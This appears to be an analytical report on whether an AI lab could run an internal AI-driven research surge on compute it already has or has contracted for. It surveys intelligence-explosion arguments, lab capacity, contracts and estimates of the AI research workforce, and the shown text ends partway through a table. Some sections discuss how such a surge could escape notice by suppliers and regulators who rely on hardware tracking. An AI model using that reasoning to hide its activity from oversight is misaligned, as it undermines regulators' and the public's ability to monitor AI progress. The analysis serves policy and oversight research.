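# Whether an internal AI research surge could run on a lab's existing compute and capital

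## What it would mean to run a research surge on existing resources

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models partly by using more computer chips and partly by finding better methods for the chips they have. To find better methods, researchers propose a change to a model's design, training or data, test it on chips, and build whatever works into the next model. AI systems already do a growing share of this research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's own figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and, by August, completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

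If AI systems took over most of the research that people still do at an AI lab, the lab's AI progress might speed up sharply before it released the results to the public. This report calls such a speed-up an internal surge. The question is whether a lab could run one on the chips, electricity and money it already has or has contracted for, or would soon need more.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. An internal surge is more modest. It involves one lab and does not have to be self-reinforcing. If AI researchers made a lab five times faster, the lab would have had a surge even if the pace then stayed there, or fell after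 a year.

### Four uses for the same chips

"Compute" means computing power, in practice time on specialised AI chips. A lab uses it in four ways. Training compute goes to the final training runs, the long computations that produce the models a lab uses or sells. Experiment compute goes to testing research ideas, including trial training runs whose models never become products. The rest is inference compute, which runs finished models, either to serve customers or to work as AI researchers inside the lab.

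Final training runs accounted for a small part of spending on research compute in the one case with a public breakdown. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it combines press reports of total spending with Epoch's own costing of each model. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute at the time, so the money bought cloud services. The existing resources of a lab in that position are mainly contracts for cloud computing.

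A surge is conceivable because a lab can switch chips from one use to another, and training a model takes far more compute than running a single copy of it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that a lab with enough chips to train a leading model of that time could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues say that if AI systems reached expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's current compute could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

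The condition about how much compute the AI researchers need matters a lot. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Chips running AI researchers are also unavailable for running experiments, training the next model or serving paying customers.

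### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up AI progress. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, and the better AI systems that result improve them again. In the chip technology loop, AI does semiconductor research and design, so that each new chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. Davidson et al. expect the loops to start in that order, each adding to those already running, which gives three types of intelligence explosion.

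| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth, in factors of ten | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Research and engineering at AI labs | Training a new model (about 3 months) | ~50% | ~12 | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| Software plus chip technology | The above, plus research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and making new chips (many months) | ~75% | ~18 | The same owners, with indirect power for the chip supply chain |
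| Full stack | All of the above, plus the physical labour of chip production | Building new chip factories (years) | ~90% | ~23 | The same owners, the chip supply chain and much of heavy industry |

Growth here means growth in "effective compute", which counts a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of chips. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough. For example, about five of the 12 factors of ten for software come from comparing a human-level AI trained with an assumed 10^29 arithmetic operations to the roughly 10^24 they attribute to a human's learning. The other seven are a guess at how far software could go beyond the brain. The probabilities also leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. A distant physical limit is weak evidence about any particular lab, which could run short of money or experiments long before it reached that limit.

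Only a software explosion could take place within one lab's existing resources, because the other two types by definition need new chips from other companies' factories. The question is therefore whether the software loop can sustain a surge by itself.

One clear advantage of the software loop is speed. A lab that finds a better training method can apply it to the chips already in its data centres, and the main delay is training the next model. Labs can also fine-tune an existing model, or give it better tools and instructions, in much less time than a full training run takes. A new chip design has to be manufactured first. Factories can start making it within weeks, according to Davidson and colleagues, but they might need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. (That figure uses the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue as a proxy for output, and a lab could wait less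 if it claimed a larger share of the new chips.) Building new factories takes years.

AI is also likely to take over software research before the other two activities. The work is entirely digital, and labs can observe their own staff and generate their own training data. Chip research depends more on specialists who work at other companies and pass on their knowledge in person.

The software loop would still take time. Davidson and colleagues now consider the older picture of a leap to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and training takes months. They find a "bumpy" scenario plausible, in which software progress races ahead by about three orders of magnitude, slows down, and resumes only after a long industrial build-up. In that scenario, a lab would have its surge on existing resources and then need to buy more chips.

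### The two positions

Eth and Davidson, at one end of the debate, argue that software gains could compound on a fixed stock of chips. They put the recent doubling time of AI software efficiency at about six months and say a sudden abundance of AI researchers might cut it to a month or two. Each improvement then makes the AI workforce larger or more able, but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, progress keeps accelerating, and the first systems able to automate all the research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. Eth and Davidson think this outcome "at least decently likely", provided that people do not intervene. They concede that a shortage of experiments and the length of training runs would slow the process, though they expect AI researchers to find ways around both.

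The opposing view is that a lab would soon need more compute to sustain a surge, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that if extra thinking is a poor substitute for extra experiments, the acceleration ends when the lab runs short of compute and has to obtain more chips. They consider an explosion driven by software alone unlikely. An earlier Epoch AI post, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, was more neutral. It said the data allowed for such an explosion but gave no strong evidence for it, partly because software and hardware had historically improved together.

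Erdil made the same case with Tamay Besiroglu after the two left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil described a lab whose software efficiency rises by many factors of ten while its chips stay "fairly fixed", and asked how far the lab could get before the chips limited it. Nobody has run that experiment, so the answer is unknown, and Besiroglu called the available data quite poor.

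The two camps disagree less than they appear to. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. That is a demanding threshold, and he thought it would probably be missed. He added that he was not sure he disagreed with Epoch on the bottom line. Patel asked Besiroglu, a sceptic, how likely a software-only explosion would be if AI reached general human ability as early as 2027. Besiroglu answered "quite high", because reaching it that early would mean that software had achieved a great deal with modest amounts of compute. His scepticism therefore depends partly on his timeline. Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does only around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner.

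Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still find the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data. Eth and Davidson, who are optimistic about software, are among the 22 authors, so this is not a neutral judgement, but it does show that the optimists have not declared the question settled.

### Why it matters who else is involved

A lab that needs no new compute or capital can run a research surge alone, because its managers decide how to use its chips and its AI systems do the work. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it, because labs use their newest systems internally first and current reporting laws cover internal use poorly. Davidson and colleagues add that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

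If a lab needs more compute than it has, chipmakers and cloud companies must agree to supply it, investors or lenders must agree to pay for it, and a utility must have electricity to sell. Any of them might notice something odd about the request or refuse it. Eth and Davidson observe that most proposals for regulating AI rely on controlling hardware, for example by tracking who holds large stocks of chips. Under such rules, regulators would detect a surge much sooner if it depended on new hardware than if it ran on hardware the lab already had.

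Arguments about all this often run together three questions that can have different answers.

To start a surge on existing resources, a lab would need AI systems good enough to do the research and enough chips to run them in large numbers while experiments continue. Even on the compute-limited view, a surge could start, though it would later end.

A surge that falls short of an explosion can still be large. Eth and Davidson describe a case where the first doubling of software capability takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Progress slows throughout, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The one-month starting point is an assumption, so the case is an illustration rather than a forecast. The models behind such figures also assume that the stock of chips stops growing on the day AI takes over the research. Real labs have scheduled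 compute, meaning capacity under contract that will arrive without a new order, so they have more room for a surge than the models allow.

A lab that had to buy more compute for a surge might still keep the surge secret from its suppliers, because labs buy compute all the time and one more large order could look like ordinary growth. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But a supplier without enough stock could turn the lab down, and so halt the surge without knowing about it.

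The first step in judging whether a lab could run a research surge on existing resources is to count the chips it has in service or on order and estimate how many it could move from products and training to AI researchers. The second is to test whether research would speed up on those chips, given the need for experiments and the time it takes to train each successor model. The third is to work out how long the money would last and how far ahead the lab must order new chips and power. What suppliers, investors and utilities would learn, and when, can be determined only after these steps.

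## Counting the compute a lab already has or has on order

AI companies usually state their computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power their data centres can draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Analysts also convert different types of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would give the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

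A lab's "existing compute" can mean three different amounts. The smallest is compute in service, the chips the lab can use today. A larger count adds scheduled compute, which suppliers have agreed to deliver. The largest also adds expansion options, which let the lab take more capacity on terms it has negotiated. These amounts can differ greatly. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW in service, but by April 2026 it had secured more than 10 GW of infrastructure in the United States, as it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

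The best count for judging whether a surge would need outsiders is compute in service plus scheduled compute. A lab whose contracts will double its fleet within a year can grow during a surge without a new order or any new agreement from outsiders. Options to buy chips count for less, because the lab still has to exercise them, the supplier has to have the chips, and someone usually has to finance them. For example, Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to buy "up to" 2 GW of chips from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). The 2 GW is a ceiling, so not all of it should be counted as scheduled.

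Scheduled compute also needs a date. Chips that arrive in 2028 cannot help with a surge in 2027.

### What the labs have running

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives the clearest yearly compute figures for any lab. OpenAI had 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Figures for 2026 are less certain. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5–6 GW by the end of the year.

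Sources disagree about how much compute Anthropic will have. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, reported in November that the company would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, citing two unnamed people who knew its plans. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's data centres, gave 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and over 15 GW for 2028. The difference for 2026 could be as large as Anthropic's whole fleet a year earlier, which was 1.4 GW according to an internal OpenAI memo. Anthropic gave no gigawatt figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so outsiders cannot easily tell which figures are right.

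SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported 1.4 GW of capacity on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier (Heffernan, *SpaceX*). xAI cannot use all of it, because SpaceX rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 300 MW, to Anthropic and has agreed to rent about 110,000 chips to Google from October. Anyone who adds up the labs' capacities can easily count the rented chips twice.

Google and Meta own most of their chips, but their AI labs share them with the rest of the company. Epoch AI estimated that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and guessed that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which it split between its AI lab and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. "Existing compute" is also ambiguous for these two companies because the parent could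 reassign chips from other work to its lab.

| Lab | Capacity | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.9 GW | End of 2025 | Company figure |
| OpenAI | 5–6 GW | End of 2026 | Outside forecasts, cited in May |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | End of 2025 | OpenAI's estimate of its rival |
| Anthropic | More than 3.5 GW, or 5 GW | 2026 | Unnamed sources; a newsletter |
| xAI | 1.4 GW, part of it rented out | 30 June 2026 | SpaceX's quarterly filing |
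| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Epoch AI's guess at its share of Google's chips |
| Meta's AI lab | Roughly 1 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Epoch AI's guess at its share of Meta's chips |

The largest single sites now have about as much capacity as whole fleets did a year ago. Heffernan, citing Epoch AI's database as of 6 October 2026, listed 1,632 MW live at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana and 910 MW at Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana. Rainier housed much of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025.

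Measuring a lab's compute in gigawatts understates its growth, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power, on Epoch AI's estimate, grew about fourfold each year. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 million per gigawatt, compared with about 0.67 million per gigawatt in its older fleet.

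Rapid growth in compute is normal for the leading labs. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15% of the chips in operation at the end of that year. OpenAI's recent rate of progress already depended on its compute growing fourfold each year. If deliveries only doubled its fleet in a year, OpenAI would have more chips for a surge, but its compute would be growing more slowly than its researchers are used to.

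### What they have on order

OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone*, alongside a funding round in February 2026, that it would use 3 GW of Nvidia systems for inference and 2 GW for training. These will be Vera Rubin systems, the generation after the Blackwell chips it was then using, and will add to the Nvidia systems it already had running at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI gave no delivery dates. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* that OpenAI also committed to at least 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and expanded its existing Amazon contract over eight years.

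OpenAI and Oracle have agreed to develop 4.5 GW across several sites in the United States, in addition to their first campus in Abilene, Texas. The Abilene campus is already in use, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. ServerNews reported in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) that the campus was nearly complete by late November 2026. Oracle also expected to finish handing over racks of Vera Rubin chips within weeks at a second Texas campus, in Shackelford County, which is designed for about 1 GW. ServerNews also describes a five-year contract under which OpenAI will buy computing capacity from Oracle starting in 2027.

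Smaller contracts can have firmer dates. OpenAI agreed in November to rent 457 MW of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave for six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). ServerNews reports in *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* that OpenAI should get access to the first chips in the first half of 2027 and to all of them by early 2028. If OpenAI began a surge in January 2027, it would have only part of this capacity in the first year.

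Anthropic's prospectus has more detail on terms. The table below draws on the Tom's Hardware summary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and leaves out two smaller cloud suppliers, Nscale and Lambda. SpaceXAI is the part of SpaceX that includes xAI.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Delivery and term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
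| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom | Leased TPU equipment | Five-year leases; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | No |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Full capacity expected in December 2026; runs into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
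| AMD | AMD chips | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a similar breach by AMD |

These terms suggest that Anthropic could start a surge at the end of 2026 and receive large deliveries throughout 2027 without further negotiation. Other sources give some of the capacities. In May, Epoch AI reported that Amazon was aiming to bring 1 GW of Trainium online for Anthropic in 2026, and the first batch of leased TPU equipment totals more than 1 GW.

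The SpaceX contract gives Anthropic less security than the others. Either party can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which cited SpaceX's filing. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore take back chips Anthropic is using within a single research surge. Those chips belong in a count of compute in service, but it would be unwise to rely on them for a full year.

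### Who owns the chips, and how take-or-pay works

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI owned no data centres in February 2026, according to *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* (Tom's Hardware), although it had a say in the design of the sites it used. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Those leases measure, in dollars, how much of Anthropic's compute is scheduled but not yet in service.

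Several companies can own parts of one site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement at Lake Mariner, one of five sites with a combined 1.43 GW that the cloud company Fluidstack will provide to Anthropic. The developer TeraWulf is building the site's buildings, which its project companies own. Fluidstack rents them for ten years, with two options to extend by five years that wouldn't add any chips, and Anthropic leases the capacity from Fluidstack. A separate company owns the TPU equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Lenders pay for that equipment in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

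All these companies made their commitments before the chips were running. They would not need to make a new decision to deliver during a surge, but a failure by any one of them could delay delivery.

Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations either cannot be cancelled or require payment regardless of use, according to *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (Observer, 2026), which relied on Reuters' account of a confidential filing.

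Suppose a lab has a take-or-pay contract for 1 GW and moves half of that capacity from serving customers to research. Its bill from the supplier stays the same. The lab loses the revenue from those customers, but it does not need more chips or credit from the supplier. Take-or-pay therefore makes a surge on existing compute easier to start, but it also makes the lab's costs hard to cut if the surge disappoints.

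Anthropic can leave its contract with Nscale if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, and it pays only for capacity it has received and accepted. These terms protect Anthropic's money, but canceling a late delivery would not provide the chips needed for a surge.

OpenAI describes its contracts as more flexible. Friar wrote that the company commits capital in stages, in response to demand. She added in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that technical and commercial milestones help decide when projects go ahead. That flexibility makes OpenAI's scheduled compute less certain. If OpenAI took chips from customers to run a surge, its sales might fall short of the milestones that would justify the next stage of building.

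### Why announced gigawatts are not usable gigawatts

By the end of February 2026, OpenAI had announced 5 GW of Nvidia systems, 2 GW of Amazon chips, 4.5 GW of Oracle capacity, 6 GW of AMD chips, 10 GW of chips it was designing with Broadcom, and 0.75 GW from Cerebras, a maker of very large chips. The total is about 28 GW, roughly 15 times the capacity OpenAI had in service two months earlier.

The total is misleading, partly because it counts some capacity twice. Some announcements cover chips and others cover data centres, so an Nvidia system in an Oracle data centre would appear under both companies. Similarly, ServerNews describes the TensorWave contract as an extension of OpenAI's partnership with AMD, so the contract's 457 MW may already be part of the 6 GW.

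The announcements also differ in how binding they are. The Broadcom figure came from a term sheet, which outlines a deal before a full contract exists. OpenAI (2025) announced at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems in September 2025 after signing a letter of intent. Nvidia's chief financial officer said in December that the two companies had still not completed a definitive agreement, and the February announcement was for 5 GW.

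Even a signed lease can be for capacity that will take years to build. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease covers more than five times the capacity of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. At River Bend in Louisiana, a much smaller 245 MW site, crews began levelling the land in February 2026, and Anthropic expects the site to start operating in 2027, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relayed a Financial Times report.

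Compute on order can arrive late or not at all. ServerNews reports that gas supply problems will delay the opening of Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW site for Oracle and OpenAI. The site would provide more capacity than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. In August 2026, TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW in Texas from the developer Fermi, but the two companies missed the deadline for completing the deal, and Fermi ended the agreement within a few months.

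A finished building may still contain no working chips. Tom's Hardware, in *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, put SpaceX's existing data centre capacity at about 3 GW, but warned that some newly visible buildings might not have their racks yet. Even after hardware is delivered, installing it takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, although it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips enter use one quarter after sale, about 16 million of them would have been running by then. If the lag is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

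Electricity can limit a lab's usable compute even after the chips are running. At OpenAI's planned data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, the utility will be able to cut the power supply by up to 1,000 MW when grid demand is high, according to *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI would then have to pause some of its work or move it elsewhere.

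Compute attributed to a lab may also be unavailable for its research. Cloud companies such as Microsoft run OpenAI's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI thought counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not control the chips.

### An illustrative lab

The implications for a surge are easier to work out for a hypothetical lab, whose figures here are all round-number assumptions. The lab has 2 GW in service, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and contracts for another 2 GW that will arrive within a year. It has no expansion options.

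| Use | Share of fleet | Capacity today | Capacity after a year, at the same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 1.0 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Experiments | 40% | 0.8 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Final training runs | 5% | 0.1 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Running AI researchers | 5% | 0.1 GW | 0.2 GW |

The assumed growth is cautious by recent standards, since OpenAI has been tripling its power capacity each year and Anthropic reportedly aims to double its own in 2027. The assumed share of compute for customers may be too high, since Anthropic used a smaller share for them in the first half of 2026. With a higher share, the lab starts with less research compute but has more customer compute it could move to research.

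The lab's 2 GW would equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch AI found for OpenAI's fleet, and roughly 90,000 of those run AI researchers. If the new capacity arrives at a steady 0.5 GW a quarter, the lab has 3 GW after six months and 4 GW after twelve, averaging 3 GW over the year. If deliveries start three months late but keep the same pace, it ends the year with 3.5 GW and averages about 2.6 GW. A surge that needed the full 4 GW would have to wait, but even the late schedule gives the lab 75% more capacity by the end of the year without a new order.

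## Moving compute from products and training to AI researchers

The illustrative lab runs its AI researchers on 5% of its chips. To run more AI researchers without buying more chips, it would have to reassign chips from serving customers, running experiments or doing final training runs. The gain depends on how many chips each of those uses has and how much research the AI researchers can do per chip.

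### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. Running models for customers cost another $1.8 billion.

The 10% is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, from ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, and even the higher one is only a quarter of the research budget.

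The pattern is similar at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of training each company's models. Final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, even though the two companies spent only $141 million and $216 million on research compute. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments often leave chips idle while researchers wait for results or fix failed jobs.

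Final training runs are therefore a poor source of chips for a surge. The illustrative lab could double its AI researchers' compute by cancelling every final run, but it would produce no successor models. Serving customers and running experiments each use far more compute than final runs do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute, or roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. That share is close to the 50% assumed for the illustrative lab's customers.

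### The shift toward AI researchers so far

OpenAI has already begun moving research compute to AI systems. Its staff were slow to adopt them at first. According to OpenAI, through August 2025 the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on Codex, the company's coding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) stated that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, and that internal token use by agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown about 22-fold.

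The 100-fold figure is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. It could have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications for a surge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, could find no data on how much labs spend on inference for research. They thought this spending was probably still low compared with spending on researchers' salaries and experiments.

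OpenAI's later figures allow a rough check. OpenAI says that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A tenth of researchers were therefore using at least $7,000 and another four-tenths at least $600, so the average was at least $940 a day. If OpenAI has 2,000 researchers (an assumption) and they kept this up all year, their use would come to at least about $690 million at those prices, or 1.4% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

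The true average could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000. But customer prices presumably include a profit margin, so the chips cost OpenAI less than these sums. A few percent of total compute seems a reasonable guess, so the illustrative lab's 5% is plausible, though perhaps a little high.

Fortune (2026) observed that a few people seem comfortable directing many agents, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile of use use about twelve times as much as the median researcher. For most of the staff, then, the number of chips may not yet be limiting the AI workforce. They may not have enough suitable work to delegate, or enough time to check the results.

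Anthropic's figure of 26% for August, up from 1% in March according to Chan and colleagues, is a share of research work. It does not measure how many chips the AI systems used or how much faster research became. AI systems may have taken over the easier quarter of the work while the hardest projects still waited for people. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Even the figure for AI-written code covers only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. A lab could automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people to choose what to investigate.

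Some of OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring research output. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the compute available to researchers had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success charts.

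Estimates also differ on how much the reported productivity gains speed up overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work five times faster would be enough. On either estimate, labs can report large gains for individual researchers well before the pace of AI progress doubles.

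### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate an AI workforce in the millions by dividing the tokens a lab can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one researcher's day of work. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. For a researcher's day of work, they use about 500,000 tokens, the average that AI systems produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks.

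10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

The result is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The 10 trillion tokens would take all of OpenAI's inference compute, so OpenAI could run a workforce of 20 million only if it stopped serving customers. The 500,000 tokens are also a questionable measure of a day's work. That is how much the AI systems wrote in up to eight hours, and they might need more or fewer tokens to match what an expert gets done in that time.

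Chan and colleagues follow a method that Epoch AI had used a year earlier with different inputs. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first divided the roughly 10^25 operations that OpenAI's inference chips could perform each day by the 100 to 600 billion that GPT-5 probably needed per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second multiplied the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sent each day by perhaps 4,000 tokens per message, then added other uses to reach about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

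Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a workday needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which would give 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

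The software tasks seem the better guide to research, because they record how many tokens an AI system used on work that people had timed. Their lowest figure, 800,000 tokens a day, is still above the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues use. At GPT-5's rate, the 10 trillion tokens in Chan and colleagues' estimate would support about 1 to 12 million researchers, so 20 million looks high as a central estimate, though it is well within the uncertainty.

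Comparing the chips with human brains gives a much smaller number. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's inference chips in late 2025 had the computing power of only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI included this number for comparison but did not use it in its estimate. It would be the more relevant number if expert-level research turned out to need as much computation as a brain performs.

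OpenAI's internal spending shows how far today's agents are from the systems in these estimates. If a quarter of the median researcher's $600 a day pays for output from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, at $30 per million tokens, it buys 5 million tokens, or ten researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. The median researcher at OpenAI probably isn't getting the work of ten extra colleagues yet, given how often people have to rescue the longer tasks. Chan and colleagues' estimate applies to future systems that match experts but cost about the same to run as today's.

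### Whether expert-level systems would cost more to run

The condition about running costs is the weakest part of the estimate, because a lab could meet it on cost per token and still fail it on cost per finished task.

The price per token and the price per task can change by different amounts because AI systems differ in how many tokens they need. On an index of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used less than half as many output tokens as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but OpenAI estimated that it cost only about a third less. Sol's "ultra" setting has four copies of the model work on a task in parallel by default, which uses more tokens at the same price per token. It raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%.

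The first AI system to match an expert researcher might work in a similar way, with many copies exploring alternatives and checking each other for days. A researcher-day could then cost a hundred times more, even if tokens cost no more than they do today. Eth and Davidson describe a more extreme case, in which each second of expert thought takes thousands of seconds of computation.

High running costs might not last. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that pace, a system that cost 100 times too much would become affordable in a little under two years. Part of the historical fall came from better hardware, so costs would fall more slowly during a surge on existing chips, unless the AI researchers themselves sped up the savings.

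Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per chip. The illustrative lab now runs AI researchers on 90,000 chips. Moving half of its customer compute to them would raise that to 540,000.

| Compute needed per AI researcher | Workforce on 5% of the fleet | Workforce on 30% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
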